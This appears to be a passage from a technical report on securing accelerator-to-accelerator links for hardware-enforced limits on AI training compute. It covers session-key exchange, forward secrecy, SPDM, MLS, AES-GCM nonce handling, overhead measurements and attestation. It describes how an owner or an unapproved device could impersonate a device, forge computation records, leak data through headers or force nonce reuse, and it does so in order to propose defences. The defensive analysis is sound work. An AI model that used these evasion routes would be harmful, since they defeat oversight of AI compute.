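A more basic gap in the published steps is that A1 cannot verify who sent a message by decrypting it, since anyone can encrypt a message with A1's public key.

Suppose an attacker connects an unapproved accelerator, X, to the network. X makes up a session key, encrypts it with A1's public key and sends it to A1 under A4's device ID. A1 decrypts the key and loads it as the key for A4. From then on, A1 accepts data from X as if A4 had sent it, and rejects A4's real data, which fails to decrypt.

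The optional approval check in step 6 does not prevent this, because X can attach a copy of the valid approval certificate, which confirms that A4 may send to A1.

X still can't read the cluster's traffic, because approved devices encrypt their session keys only for the receivers on their lists, so it can't participate fully in joint training. But it can send data into the cluster, which could include the results of undeclared work and false records of the computation behind them. That may be enough to break a rule that caps the total computation that goes into a model.

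The seven steps include no signature on the session key. Petrie and Aarne may have left it out of a short summary, since their design goals call for authenticated communication. Their periodic signatures would also expose X the first time A1 checked one against A4's public key. But they describe those signatures as an optional defence against compromised devices, so an engineer who implemented only the seven steps would leave the exchange open to X.

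A4 could close it by signing each delivery with its private key. The signature has to cover the receiver's ID as well as the session key. Otherwise, A1 could decrypt the signed key, encrypt it again for B2 and pass it off as a delivery from A4. The signature also has to cover something new each time, or an attacker who had extracted an old session key could replay its delivery months later. As with Petrie's licences, the receiver could first send a random number for the sender to include in what it signs.

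### Recorded traffic and stolen private keys

Signing the deliveries does not protect old traffic, because each device keeps its factory-made key pair for years. An attacker can record encrypted traffic along with the deliveries from step 5. If the attacker later obtains A1's private key, perhaps by opening A1's enclosure after the owner has sold or scrapped the device, they can decrypt the old deliveries to A1 and recover the sender keys of A2, A3 and A4. Those keys decrypt everything the three devices sent in the recorded sessions, including A4's messages to B1. In a cluster of 1,024 devices where every device sends to every other, one stolen private key would expose the recorded traffic of the other 1,023.

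Recording all the traffic would be expensive, because a GPU's 50-gigabyte-per-second connection to other racks would carry about 233 petabytes in 54 days at full speed. But a thief who wants the finished model needs only one copy of the weights, and Llama 3's 810 gigabytes would cross that connection in about 16 seconds.

A protocol has forward secrecy if stealing a long-term key does not expose earlier sessions. The standard way to get it is ephemeral Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two devices create temporary secrets, use them once and erase them.

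The method uses a large prime number p and a number g, both public. A4 picks a random secret a and sends A1 g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. A1 picks its own random secret b and sends A4 g^b mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, so both get g^(ab) mod p.

For example, with small numbers, let p = 23, g = 5, a = 3 and b = 7. A4 sends 5^3 mod 23 = 10, and A1 sends 5^7 mod 23 = 17. A4 then calculates 17^3 mod 23 and A1 calculates 10^7 mod 23, and both get 14. An eavesdropper who has 23, 5, 10 and 17 could easily find this secret, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do so in a useful time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

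The devices use the result to derive keys and then erase a and b. A thief who opens A1 a year later finds its long-term private key but not b, so the recording stays unreadable.

Diffie-Hellman alone does not let either device verify who is at the other end. An attacker between them could run one exchange with A4 and another with A1, and read the data while relaying it. To prevent this, each device signs the temporary values with its long-term private key. Because the long-term key now only proves identity, someone who steals it can impersonate the device in future sessions but cannot decrypt old ones.

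### How SPDM and TLS 1.3 do it

Hardware makers already have a standard for this kind of exchange, the *SPDM Specification* from the industry association DMTF. It defines the Security Protocol and Data Model, which hardware components use to identify one another, report their firmware and agree on keys. Engineers from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Intel contributed to version 1.4, published in May 2025. The SPDM specifications became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

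If A4 and A1 already have each other's public keys, an SPDM handshake takes four messages:

1. A4 sends its temporary public value and 32 random bytes.
2. A1 replies with its own temporary value, its own random bytes and a signature over the exchange so far.
3. A4 checks the signature. It then sends its own signature, and a code that it could compute only with the new shared secret.
4. A1 checks both and replies, which completes the handshake.

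The random bytes prevent an attacker from replaying an old handshake, and the code in the third message provides the confirmation that the published protocol lacks. SPDM makes A4's signature optional, because a server checking one of its own components may not need to identify itself. A cluster would have to require the signature, or X could start a handshake with A1 in A4's place.

SPDM also works with either source of public keys from step 3. A device can present a certificate chain, or the other device can already hold the first device's public key from setup in a trusted environment. The second option corresponds to a local table.

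SPDM also offers ML-KEM as a quantum-resistant alternative to Diffie-Hellman. A4 sends a temporary ML-KEM public key, and A1 uses it to encrypt a random secret that only A4 can recover. This resembles step 5 of the published protocol, except that the public key is new for each session and both devices erase their secrets afterwards. Encrypting a session key with the receiver's public key would therefore give forward secrecy if receivers issued signed temporary keys instead of using their factory keys.

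TLS 1.3, which protects most connections to websites, has moved in the same direction. Earlier versions let a browser encrypt a secret with the server's fixed public key, much as A4 does in step 5. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* lists the removal of that option among the main changes, and every public-key exchange in version 1.3 provides forward secrecy. As in SPDM, the server signs the handshake and both sides confirm that they have the same keys. The current text, a revision of the 2018 standard, also forbids reusing a temporary value across connections. SPDM only recommends a new one each time, so a guarantee processor could save work by using the same one for all its handshakes. A single stolen temporary secret would then expose all of those links.

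Forward secrecy depends on erasing the temporary secrets. Rescorla warns that a device that fails to erase them has in effect created more long-term keys to protect. The guarantee processor would need memory it can reliably wipe, and auditors would want to check that its firmware erases the secrets.

These handshakes can be combined with sender keys. A4 would first run a handshake with each of its four receivers, then send each one A4's sender key, encrypted with the secret the two devices share. A handshake between A1 and A2 covers deliveries in both directions, so the example needs only 13 handshakes for its 25 deliveries, and a cluster of 1,024 devices needs at most 523,776. Each handshake takes more computation than the single encryption in step 5, since both devices must sign and check signatures. The deliveries then take little computation, because they no longer use public-key encryption.

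A handshake sends data in both directions, even on a one-way link such as the one from A4 to B1. The guarantee processors write these messages, so B1's accelerator has no direct control over them. But SPDM messages have an optional field for extra data, with a recommended limit of 1,024 bytes. The guarantee processor should leave this field empty so that nobody can use it to pass information back to group A.

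NVIDIA's H100 already uses SPDM, but between a GPU and its host computer rather than between GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces the process using a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver. The driver and a small processor on the GPU use one SPDM session to agree on a master secret, then derive all the other keys from it. Eight circuits that copy data in and out of the GPU use 32 of these keys, with separate keys for each direction and for the operating system's and the user's programs. Two security processors on the GPU use six each, which brings the total to 44. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total.

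A cluster could use the same technique to create pairwise keys with little extra work. Once A4 and A1 have a shared secret, they can derive one key for each direction with a few hashes, so no keys need to be delivered. The remaining drawback of pairwise keys is having to encrypt the same data several times.

### Group key agreement

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* names another approach, continuous group key agreement, but does not work it out. All members of a group share one secret, which they replace whenever a member joins, leaves or needs new keys.

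The Internet Engineering Task Force has standardised a version for encrypted group chats, called Messaging Layer Security (MLS, RFC 9420). The standard compares it with sender keys, which some chat applications use. Sender keys can protect past messages if the members add a hash ratchet, in which everyone who holds a key replaces it with its hash at agreed times and erases the original. This requires no messages, and someone who steals the current key cannot compute earlier keys from it.

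But the thief can compute future keys as easily as the members can, and may be able to listen in indefinitely. To prevent this, the sender has to make a new random key and deliver it to every receiver, so the work grows in proportion to the group's size. If the thief broke into a device that held everyone's keys, every sender has to do this, and the total number of messages grows with the square of the group's size.

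MLS reduces this work by arranging the members in a tree. Suppose all eight devices in the example formed one group. A1 and A2 would share a key pair, as would A3 and A4, B1 and B2, and B3 and B4. The four A devices would share another key pair, as would the four B devices, and all eight would share a secret at the top of the tree. Each device holds only the private keys of the subgroups it belongs to.

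If an attacker may have copied A1's keys, A1 needs to replace the secrets shared by its pair, its group of four and all eight devices. It encrypts the new secrets once for A2, once with the public key that A3 and A4 share, and once with the public key that B1 to B4 share. The attacker can then no longer use the copied keys to read anything new. Three encryptions reach the other seven devices, and in a group of 1,024, ten encryptions reach the other 1,023. With sender keys, the same recovery takes 1,047,552 deliveries in a cluster of 1,024 where every device sends to all the others.

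This saving depends on the shared keys being in place. If A3 leaves, it still knows the private half of the key it shared with A4, so A1 cannot use that key and has to encrypt for A4 separately. A new group starts with many shared keys missing, and frequent departures remove more. The Stack's *RFC 9420 aka Messaging Layer Security (MLS)*, an overview by people who helped develop the protocol, says that overhead grows only logarithmically "after a short warm-up period". In the worst case, a device would have to encrypt for every other member separately.

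MLS would need changes before it could control accelerators. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a protocol for messaging applications, where a few seconds' delay hardly matters. Group members must also agree on the order in which they apply changes, for example when A1 removes a device while B2 adds another.

A group secret, like Ultra Ethernet's domain keys, fits a declared network graph badly because every member can read what the others send. In the example, A and B would each need their own group, and the link from A4 to B1 would need a separate key. MLS guards against forgery by having members sign each message, which would be far too slow for accelerator traffic. The method therefore looks most useful for large groups in which every pair may communicate and membership changes often.

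### Replacing a failed device

Membership would change often in a large training run. Meta's Llama 3 run had about 8.6 interruptions a day. At that rate, a protocol would have to handle several replacements on some days.

Suppose A3 fails and is replaced by A5, a spare already listed in the declared graph. A3 still has the sender keys of A1, A2 and A4. If it works well enough to send a signed confirmation that it has erased them, A1, A2 and A4 can keep using those keys. Each delivers a copy of its key to A5, and A5 creates its own key and delivers it to all three, for a total of six deliveries.

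But a dead device can't confirm anything, and an owner could report a working device as broken, take it away and try to open its enclosure while its keys still work. The safer rule is to replace every key that A3 might still hold.

| Key | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A3's sender key | A1, A2 and A4 delete it | A3 could otherwise still send to them |
| Sender keys of A1, A2 and A4 | Replace | A3 has copies |
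| Sender keys of B1 to B4 | Keep | A3 never received them |
| A5's sender key | Create | A5 is new to the job |
| Long-term key pairs of the other devices | Keep | A3 never had their private keys |
| A3's long-term key pair | Stop accepting it | Whoever has A3 might extract its private key |

This takes 13 deliveries, three each from A1, A2 and A5 and four from A4. One of A4's deliveries goes to B1, even though B1 was not involved in the failure. If A4 used a separate key for B1, that key could stay in use and the number of deliveries would fall to 12.

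The choice of method matters much more in a large cluster. The last column of the table assumes 1,024 devices that all send to one another. The figures for group key agreement assume a tree without gaps for the 1,024 devices and, in the example, a tree for group A only.

| Method | Keys that change | Encryptions in the example | Encryptions among 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender keys, if the failed device erased its copies | The failed device's own | 6 | 2,046 |
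| Sender keys, if it may still have them | Those of every device that sent to it | 13 | 1,047,552 |
| Pairwise keys | Those for its own links | 6 | 2,046 |
| Group key agreement | The group secret | 3 | About 11 |

If 16,000 devices all send to one another and each key operation takes a millisecond, replacing every sender key would take 32 seconds, the same as at the start of the job. At 8.6 interruptions a day, this adds up to about four and a half minutes, or 0.3 per cent of the cluster's time. That is tolerable, though it would waste about 1,200 GPU-hours a day if all the accelerators had to wait.

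The devices can avoid most of this work by setting up their links with Diffie-Hellman handshakes. A1 and A2 already share a secret that A3 never had, so they can use it to encrypt their new sender keys for each other. Only A5 needs new handshakes. In the cluster of 1,024, that means 1,023 handshakes instead of more than a million public-key encryptions. However, the devices have to keep those shared secrets for as long as they might need them, which weakens forward secrecy. They could limit this weakness by running new handshakes once a day, when the cluster is less busy.

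An interruption may still require new session keys even if no device is removed. If a power cut wipes A4's encryption circuit, A4 should generate a new sender key instead of restoring the old one, because it may no longer have a reliable record of the nonces it has used. The other devices can keep their keys and send A4 new copies of them.

The changeover also needs coordination, since A4's receivers will not all load its new key at the same time. Each packet could carry a key number, and receivers could accept both the old and new keys for a few seconds. During that time, A3 could still forge messages with the old key if it were compromised and still connected. A4 should therefore stop using the old key as soon as the last receiver confirms the new one, and receivers should delete the old key after a fixed time even if a confirmation is lost.

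## Encrypting and authenticating the traffic

After step 7, A4's encryption circuit and the decryption circuits of its four receivers all hold A4's sender key. From then on, the circuits must encrypt and check every packet as fast as the link can carry it.

The protocol uses AES-GCM to encrypt and authenticate the traffic. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) defines the algorithm and is published by NIST, the American standards institute, as SP 800-38D.

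### How AES-GCM protects a packet

AES takes a 16-byte block and a key and returns another 16-byte block, which looks random to anyone without the key. AES-GCM applies AES to a series of counter values, rather than to the data itself, and uses the results to mask the data.

Suppose A4 sends A1 a packet containing 4,096 bytes of data, or 256 blocks:

1. A4's circuit chooses a 96-bit nonce that it has never used with this key.
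2. It adds a 32-bit counter to the nonce to make a 16-byte counter block. It reserves the counter value 1 for the tag, so the data use the values 2 to 257.
3. It encrypts each counter block with AES. The 256 results make up the key stream.
4. It combines the key stream with the data by XOR, which flips each data bit wherever the key stream has a 1. The result is the ciphertext.
5. It computes a tag, normally 16 bytes long, from the packet's header and the ciphertext. It then sends the nonce, header, ciphertext and tag.

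A1 has the same key and receives the nonce, so it can produce the same key stream. A second XOR flips the same bits back and restores the data.

To compute the tag, the circuit first encrypts a block of zeros, which gives a secret value H, called the hash subkey. It multiplies the first block of the header by H, XORs the result with the next block, multiplies by H again, and continues through the header, the ciphertext and a final block that records their lengths. The multiplication follows the rules of a finite field, in which the product of two 16-byte blocks is always another 16-byte block. For blocks X₁ to Xₘ, the result is

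X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H

where ⊕ means XOR. The circuit then masks this result with the AES output for the counter value 1. Without H, an attacker who changes a block cannot work out how the tag should change.

The calculation suits fast hardware because each counter block depends only on the nonce and the counter, so a circuit can encrypt many blocks at once. If the next nonce is predictable, the circuit can also prepare the key stream before the data arrive. Petrie and Aarne note that encryption then adds almost no delay, because only the XOR remains, and that the tag can follow separately. Circuits can also compute different terms of the tag's sum in parallel.

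### What the header reveals

Switches need to read a packet's destination, so the header travels unencrypted, but the tag still covers it. If someone changes the sender's ID in the header, A1 will compute a different tag and reject the packet. The tag can't cover fields that switches alter along the way, such as congestion marks.

Readable headers reveal some information. Gu and colleagues found that commands between the driver and an H100 GPU have encrypted contents but plaintext headers. One header field records how many pieces the command has, and when there is more than one, an observer can often infer the type of command. In a cluster, an observer could similarly learn which devices exchange data, how much and when.

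An accelerator that wrote its own headers could also use them to get around the declared network graph. A link of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second carries about 24 million 4,096-byte packets a second. Four spare header bytes in each packet would let the accelerator send about 780 megabits per second of unencrypted data that an unapproved device could read. The interlock should therefore write the headers itself or check every field.

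### When a tag fails

A1 computes its own tag from the packet and compares it with the one that arrived. If they differ, AES-GCM returns an error and no data. The error means that somebody or something changed the packet, but it doesn't identify which part.

Encryption alone does not give this protection. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, so an attacker who knows what a message contains can change it to anything of the same length without the key. For example, the attacker could replace a known number in a computation record with a smaller one. UALinkSec is vulnerable to this attack if the operator turns off its optional authentication.

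A1 also has to hold the decrypted data until it has checked the tag, or its accelerator could start working on forged data. This wait is short, because a 4,096-byte packet takes about 41 nanoseconds to arrive at 100 gigabytes per second, but the interlock needs enough memory to store the packets.

If a packet's tag fails the check, A1 could discard the packet and ask for another copy. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter response, in which a failed check can end the job and cause the accelerator's memory to be erased. In a large cluster, this response would let anyone who could corrupt one packet interrupt the work of thousands of devices.

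An attacker can keep guessing tags, so Dworkin recommends monitoring failed tag checks and, if necessary, limiting how many are allowed per key. The chance that a forgery succeeds is roughly the number of blocks divided by 2 to the power of the tag's length in bits. For a 4,096-byte packet with a 32-byte header, the chance is less than one in 10^36 with a 128-bit tag and about one in 17 million with a 32-bit tag, which the standard allows for special uses. An 800-gigabit link carries 17 million of these packets in 0.7 seconds.

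A correct tag also does not prove that a packet is new. An attacker could record one of A4's packets and resend it later, and the tag would still match. On the H100, both ends of a channel increase the nonce after each message, so an old message fails the check against the new nonce. This is harder on a network that loses or reorders packets, where A1 would need to read the nonce from each packet and reject any nonce it had already accepted.

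### Why a nonce must never repeat

If A4 uses the same nonce twice with the same key, it masks two packets with the same key stream. Suppose four bits of the key stream are 1010. Then 0110 in the first packet becomes 1100, and 0011 in the second becomes 1001. An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels out the key stream and gets 0101, the XOR of the original data. If they know the data in one packet, perhaps because it is part of a published model, they can work out the data in the other.

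Reusing a nonce does more lasting damage to authentication. The two packets' tags have the same mask, which also cancels out, leaving an equation that the attacker can probably solve for H. With H and a genuine packet, the attacker can compute a valid tag for a different ciphertext under that packet's nonce. Dworkin calls the uniqueness of nonces "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

A repeated nonce exposes the hash subkey, whereas Petrie and Aarne warn that it could let an attacker infer "the secret key". The attacker still cannot decrypt the rest of A4's traffic, but they can forge packets from A4 until A4 changes its key. An outsider such as the unapproved accelerator X could then forge A4's packets just as a device that holds A4's sender key can.

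The hardware's owner might cause a nonce to repeat on purpose. If a power cut reset A4's nonce counter to zero but left its key in place, the owner could cut the power, record the repeated nonces and recover H. Dworkin requires an encryption circuit to survive a power cut without repeating a nonce. The circuit can regularly save a counter value ahead of the one in use and resume from the saved value when power returns. Otherwise, it must stop encrypting until it has a new key.

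### Dividing the nonces among several circuits

A4 may need several encryption circuits to keep up with its links, and all of them use the same sender key. If each circuit started its nonce counter at zero, they would immediately repeat one another's nonces.

Dworkin suggests giving the first 32 bits of the nonce to a number that identifies the circuit, and the other 64 bits to a counter. Circuit 1 uses the nonces (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on, while circuit 2 uses (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2). Once the guarantee processor has assigned the circuit numbers, the circuits don't need to coordinate. The 32 bits allow about 4 billion numbers, so A4 could also use a different one for each receiver. Each receiver would then get an unbroken series of counter values, which would make missing packets easier to notice.

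Existing devices divide their nonces in similar ways. On the H100, several channels share the keys of one copy engine, but each channel keeps its own nonces. In the Graphcore prototype, the compiler builds each nonce from a data stream's number and the position of a piece of data within that stream. That works because Vaswani and colleagues trust the compiler to preserve the integrity of the computation. In a cluster whose owner might be the adversary, the interlock has to generate the nonces itself, because the owner could supply a compiler that repeats them.

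Sender keys make this simpler because only one device encrypts with each key. With a group key, such as the one used in an Ultra Ethernet secure domain, each member needs its own range of nonces, and a mistake by one member exposes the hash subkey they all use.

CFRG, an internet research group on cryptography, recommends a variant called AES-GCM-SIV for cases like this, where several devices share a key or cannot reliably keep count. Repeating a nonce does much less damage in this variant because the key stream also depends on the message. But the circuit therefore has to process the whole message before it starts encrypting, so it cannot prepare the key stream in advance.

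### How long one key can last

A device could avoid counting by choosing each nonce at random, but it would then have to change its key often. Dworkin limits a key to 2^32 messages, or about 4.3 billion, when the nonces are random. After that many random 96-bit nonces, the chance of a repeat is about 2^−33, half the maximum that the standard permits.

At 800 gigabits per second, a device sending 4,096-byte packets reaches this limit quickly:

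- 800 gigabits per second is 100 billion bytes per second.
- Dividing by 4,096 gives about 24.4 million packets per second.
- Dividing 2^32 by 24.4 million gives about 176 seconds.

A GPU sending 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink in packets of the same size would reach the limit in less than 20 seconds.

A key that lasts 176 seconds would have to be replaced about 26,500 times over a 54-day training run. If 16,000 devices all send to one another and each exchange takes 32 seconds, the guarantee processors would spend about 18 per cent of their time exchanging keys. A hash ratchet would avoid most of these exchanges, but a thief who already had a key could use it to derive the later ones.

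According to Dworkin, the limit does not apply to an AES-GCM implementation if all its nonces are 96 bits long and come from the deterministic method, which combines a device or circuit number with a counter. The limit does apply to random nonces of any length and to counter-based nonces of other lengths. It also applies if a device counts up from a random starting point, because the standard treats those nonces as random. The 2^32 messages are a total for the key, so eight circuits that shared a key and used random nonces would have about 540 million messages each.

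With a 64-bit counter, a circuit sending 24.4 million packets a second would take about 24,000 years to run out of nonces. Dworkin suggests protecting no more than 2^64 blocks of data with one key, a limit that an 800-gigabit link would reach sooner, after about 94 years. In practice, long before it ran out of nonces, a cluster using counters would change its keys because a device had failed or an approval had expired.

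The limit on random nonces is still a problem for other fast systems, and NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) asked for views on two ways to raise it. One is a version of GCM for a cipher with 32-byte blocks, which could allow 2^64 messages per key with random nonces. The other is to derive a new key and nonce from a longer starting value, which NIST expects to be quicker to approve. Neither option is meant to protect the hash subkey if a nonce repeats. NIST plans to develop a different type of algorithm, called an accordion mode, for that purpose.

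### What encryption should cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation AES-GCM needs by counting operations. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds, and each takes about four operations per byte, which they round to 50 operations per byte in all. Authentication typically takes about half as long as encryption, so they use 75 operations per byte for the two together. They then compare the total with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations per second.

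| Traffic on an H100 | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 billion | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| Memory | 3,000 billion | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 billion | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

These results match the published estimates of about 3, 11 and 0.5 per cent. However, the formula printed for PCIe mistakenly uses 3,000 gigabytes per second, the figure for memory, which would give 11 per cent again. The printed answer of 0.5 per cent is correct for 128 gigabytes per second, the PCIe speed that Petrie and Aarne give elsewhere in their report.

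They present these numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates and use the same percentages for computing power, energy and board space, which is a rough approximation. The H100 reaches its peak only on matrix multiplication, while AES mostly consists of table lookups and XORs, which the matrix circuits cannot do efficiently. Encryption would therefore probably use more resources than the table suggests if done in software, and fewer if done by a circuit built for AES.

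Petrie and Aarne consider a software version, in which the GPU's own programs encrypt data before writing them to memory. This would need a safe way to deliver keys to those programs, and it would enforce a limit only weakly, since the owner can usually change the programs. They prefer dedicated circuits, which can also leak less information through timing or power use.

Such circuits are already common in network cards and solid-state drives, though usually at lower speeds than NVLink requires. The Graphcore prototype had four AES-GCM circuits, two for each direction, and each handled 16 gigabytes per second, for a total of 64. NVLink on an H100 would need about 14 times that total, so the prototype's small additions to the chip are weak evidence about how much area NVLink encryption would need.

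### What it costs in practice

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measures encrypted NVLink directly, comparing four B200 GPUs with encryption on and off.

| Measurement on four B200s | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|
| Transfers by the copy engines | 11 to 12% less bandwidth |
| Transfers by the GPU's computing cores | 18% less bandwidth |
| All-reduce, which combines results from all four GPUs | 156 GB/s instead of 185 GB/s |
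| Small writes to another GPU | About four times the delay |

The benchmark gives the loss for all-reduce as 10 per cent, but the two speeds imply a loss of about 16 per cent. This matters for training, because GPUs use all-reduce to average their gradients.

These losses in link speed are much larger than the 3 per cent that Petrie and Aarne estimated for NVLink, but their estimate is of how much computing the encryption needs. An encryption circuit could use very little of the chip and still slow down its traffic, for example because tags take up space on the link. A 16-byte tag adds 0.4 per cent to a 4,096-byte packet but 12.5 per cent to a 128-byte packet.

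How much a whole job slows down depends on how long its GPUs wait for one another. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, including two seconds when the GPUs are waiting for an all-reduce. At 156 gigabytes per second instead of 185, the wait grows to about 2.4 seconds and the whole step takes 3.7 per cent longer. The slowdown would be smaller if the GPUs could keep calculating during the exchange. Mixture-of-experts models may slow down more, because they send many small pieces of data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* identifies this traffic as the most affected by the longer delay.

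Tests of complete jobs have found smaller losses. In NVIDIA's inference test on the B300, the loss was at most 7.5 per cent. Vaswani and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 5 per cent in training, although their prototype encrypted only traffic with the host computer. Neither result is a reliable estimate of the overhead for a large training run with every link encrypted.

Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require it and 20 per cent if the project has high-level support. By that standard, the 3.7 per cent increase in the example would be acceptable if regulations required it, but too high for most developers to accept voluntarily.

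### Checking only some of the traffic

An interlock may be too slow to encrypt everything, especially if engineers add it to existing hardware. For such cases, Petrie and Aarne propose randomised authenticity checks, which leave the data unencrypted and put genuine tags on only a small sample of blocks:

1. When two devices set up a connection, one privately sends the other a symmetric key and a random seed.
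2. Both use the seed to work out which blocks will have genuine tags. For example, they could repeatedly generate a random number between 0 and 2N and skip that many blocks, so that a genuine tag appears about once every N blocks.
3. The sender attaches something that looks like a tag to every block, so an attacker cannot tell which ones are genuine.
4. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags.

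If one block in 100 has a genuine tag and the receiver checks half of those, it checks one block in 200. An altered block therefore has a 99.5 per cent chance of escaping detection. If an attacker alters k blocks scattered through the traffic, the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.995^k.

| Blocks altered | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 500 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |
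| 2,000 | 0.004% |

With N = 100, the work falls by a factor of about 100. Petrie and Aarne estimate that checking an H100's NVLink traffic would then take about 0.03 per cent of its computing power. Leaving the data unencrypted also makes the scheme easier to combine with a data centre's existing security systems.

The sample has to stay secret, which complicates the hardware. If the tag circuit ran only for genuine tags, an attacker could find them by measuring its power use, so the circuit probably has to run all the time. The receiver also should not react immediately to a bad tag, because an attacker could then alter a block, watch for a reaction and learn whether that block was in the sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest slowing the connection in a partly unpredictable way instead. Receivers check only some of the genuine tags, because an attacker with a spare device could otherwise use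 it to test which blocks were safe to change.

The scheme works best against an attacker who needs to change a lot of data. If the unapproved accelerator X replaced all the data on an 800-gigabit link, the receiver would check a false block after about 200 blocks on average, or 8 microseconds. But an attacker who wants to falsify a computation record may need to change only one block, and would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. Petrie and Aarne would partly solve this by marking important blocks, such as those with computation records, so that they always get a genuine tag. They still conclude that uncertainty about the other blocks would make a guarantee much harder to reason about.

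The larger drawback is that anyone who taps a cable can read the data, so the scheme cannot keep model weights confidential. It also cannot stop an unapproved accelerator from reading the traffic, because reading it requires no key. The scheme supports only one of the three applications of encrypted connections, which is checking claims about a distributed job.

AES-GCM can be used without its encryption step, as an authentication method called GMAC, which puts a tag on every block and leaves the data readable. If authentication accounts for 25 of AES-GCM's 75 operations per byte, GMAC would take about 1.1 per cent of an H100's computing power for all its NVLink traffic. That is over 30 times the computing power used by the randomised checks in the example, but the receiver could detect a change to any single block.

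## Checking the setup before traffic flows and while it runs

AES-GCM protects a link only if the right devices hold its keys. If an unapproved accelerator has obtained a key, its packets decrypt normally. The devices therefore have to check the setup before any data pass, and people have to keep checking it while the job runs.

### The acceptance procedure

Petrie and Aarne's seven published steps include only one check of this kind, in which a receiver may optionally look for approval to communicate with a sender. The fuller procedure in the table combines their protocol with the way existing products check hardware. Each guarantee processor would run it for every device that its accelerator exchanges data with. The table shows B1 checking A4.

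| Step | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Device identity | A4's certificate or table entry, and A4's signature on a random number that B1 has just generated | The signature does not match the listed key, or two devices answer to the same ID |
| 2. Firmware and settings | A signed attestation report from A4 | A measurement differs from its reference value, or a debugging mode is on |
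| 3. Approval certificate | The authority's signature, the dates and the serial number | The signature is invalid, the certificate has expired, or B1 has already accepted a later one |
| 4. Graph | The hash of B1's own graph, the hash in the certificate and the hash from A4 | The three hashes are not identical |
| 5. Session keys | The signed key deliveries, compared with the permitted senders in the graph | A key comes from a device other than A4, B2, B3 or B4, or one of their four keys is missing |
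| 6. Opening the link | A test message that decrypts correctly with A4's key | The tag is wrong, or data reached B1's accelerator before this step |

The order matters because each piece of evidence depends on earlier ones. A4's graph hash is only as reliable as the firmware that computed it, and a report on that firmware is useful only if it comes from A4. The keys come last because loading them opens the link.

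In the example, the eight devices should hold 25 received keys in total, four at B1 and three at each of the others. A 26th key would mean that some device can read traffic it is not permitted to read under the graph.

B1's response should depend on the failure. A missing key may only be late, so B1 can wait and ask again. If a key arrives from an unlisted sender, B1 should reject it, record the event and leave its other links open. If B1 closed those links, anyone who could send it a single false key could stop its work.

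### Why a missing key must stop the data

Withholding a key blocks a connection only if an interlock without a key discards the accelerator's data. If the interlock sent the data unencrypted instead, any connection that failed a check would still carry traffic.

The interlock should therefore start with all links closed and close them again whenever it loses a key, whether from a power cut, an expired certificate or a fault.

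Some messages, including attestation reports and key deliveries, must pass before any session key exists. The guarantee processor, not the accelerator, should write and send them while the link is closed to everything else.

Closing links by default makes a cluster less reliable, because a fault in a guarantee processor can then stop a working accelerator, so Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare. If each of 16,000 devices wrongly closed its links once a year, the cluster would have about 44 stoppages a day, roughly five times the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 run.

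NVIDIA's confidential computing has a partial equivalent. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the driver accepts no work for a GPU until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set. The bit does not control which devices can read the GPU's data. The attestation software can set it after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand, and in a development mode it is on from the start. Attestation fails in that mode, so a user who runs the check will notice.

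According to the same release notes, the hardware does stop if a copy engine on an H100 runs out of nonces. Transfers between the GPU and the host processor then fail. This crashes the application, but it is safer than repeating a nonce.

### How attestation works

When A4 signs B1's random number, it proves that it holds the right private key, but B1 still has no information about A4's firmware. Attestation provides this. Gu and colleagues traced the process on a single H100, where the verifier is a program in the customer's confidential virtual machine:

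1. The GPU measures itself as it starts. A measurement is a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
2. The verifier collects five certificates, which link the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root key. It replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver that supplied it. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
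3. The verifier requests a report and sends a new random number, the challenge, with the request.
4. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records and signs it with its attestation key.
5. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions in the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values, the hashes that those versions should produce.
6. It compares every measurement with the lists. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

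The challenge ensures that the report is current. Without it, an owner could record a report while A4 was running approved firmware, load different firmware and then send the old report.

An H100 refuses firmware that lacks NVIDIA's signature, but that check is not enough. Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware can still have flaws, and that NVIDIA may have withdrawn it after signing it. Anyone who controls the host computer can also change the GPU's security settings.

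A matching hash shows which file the GPU loaded, not whether the file is safe. NVIDIA writes the firmware and publishes the reference values, so the check shows only that the GPU is running something NVIDIA approved. The guarantee processor's source code would be public, so each state could compile it and calculate the reference values itself, provided the same source always compiled to exactly the same file.

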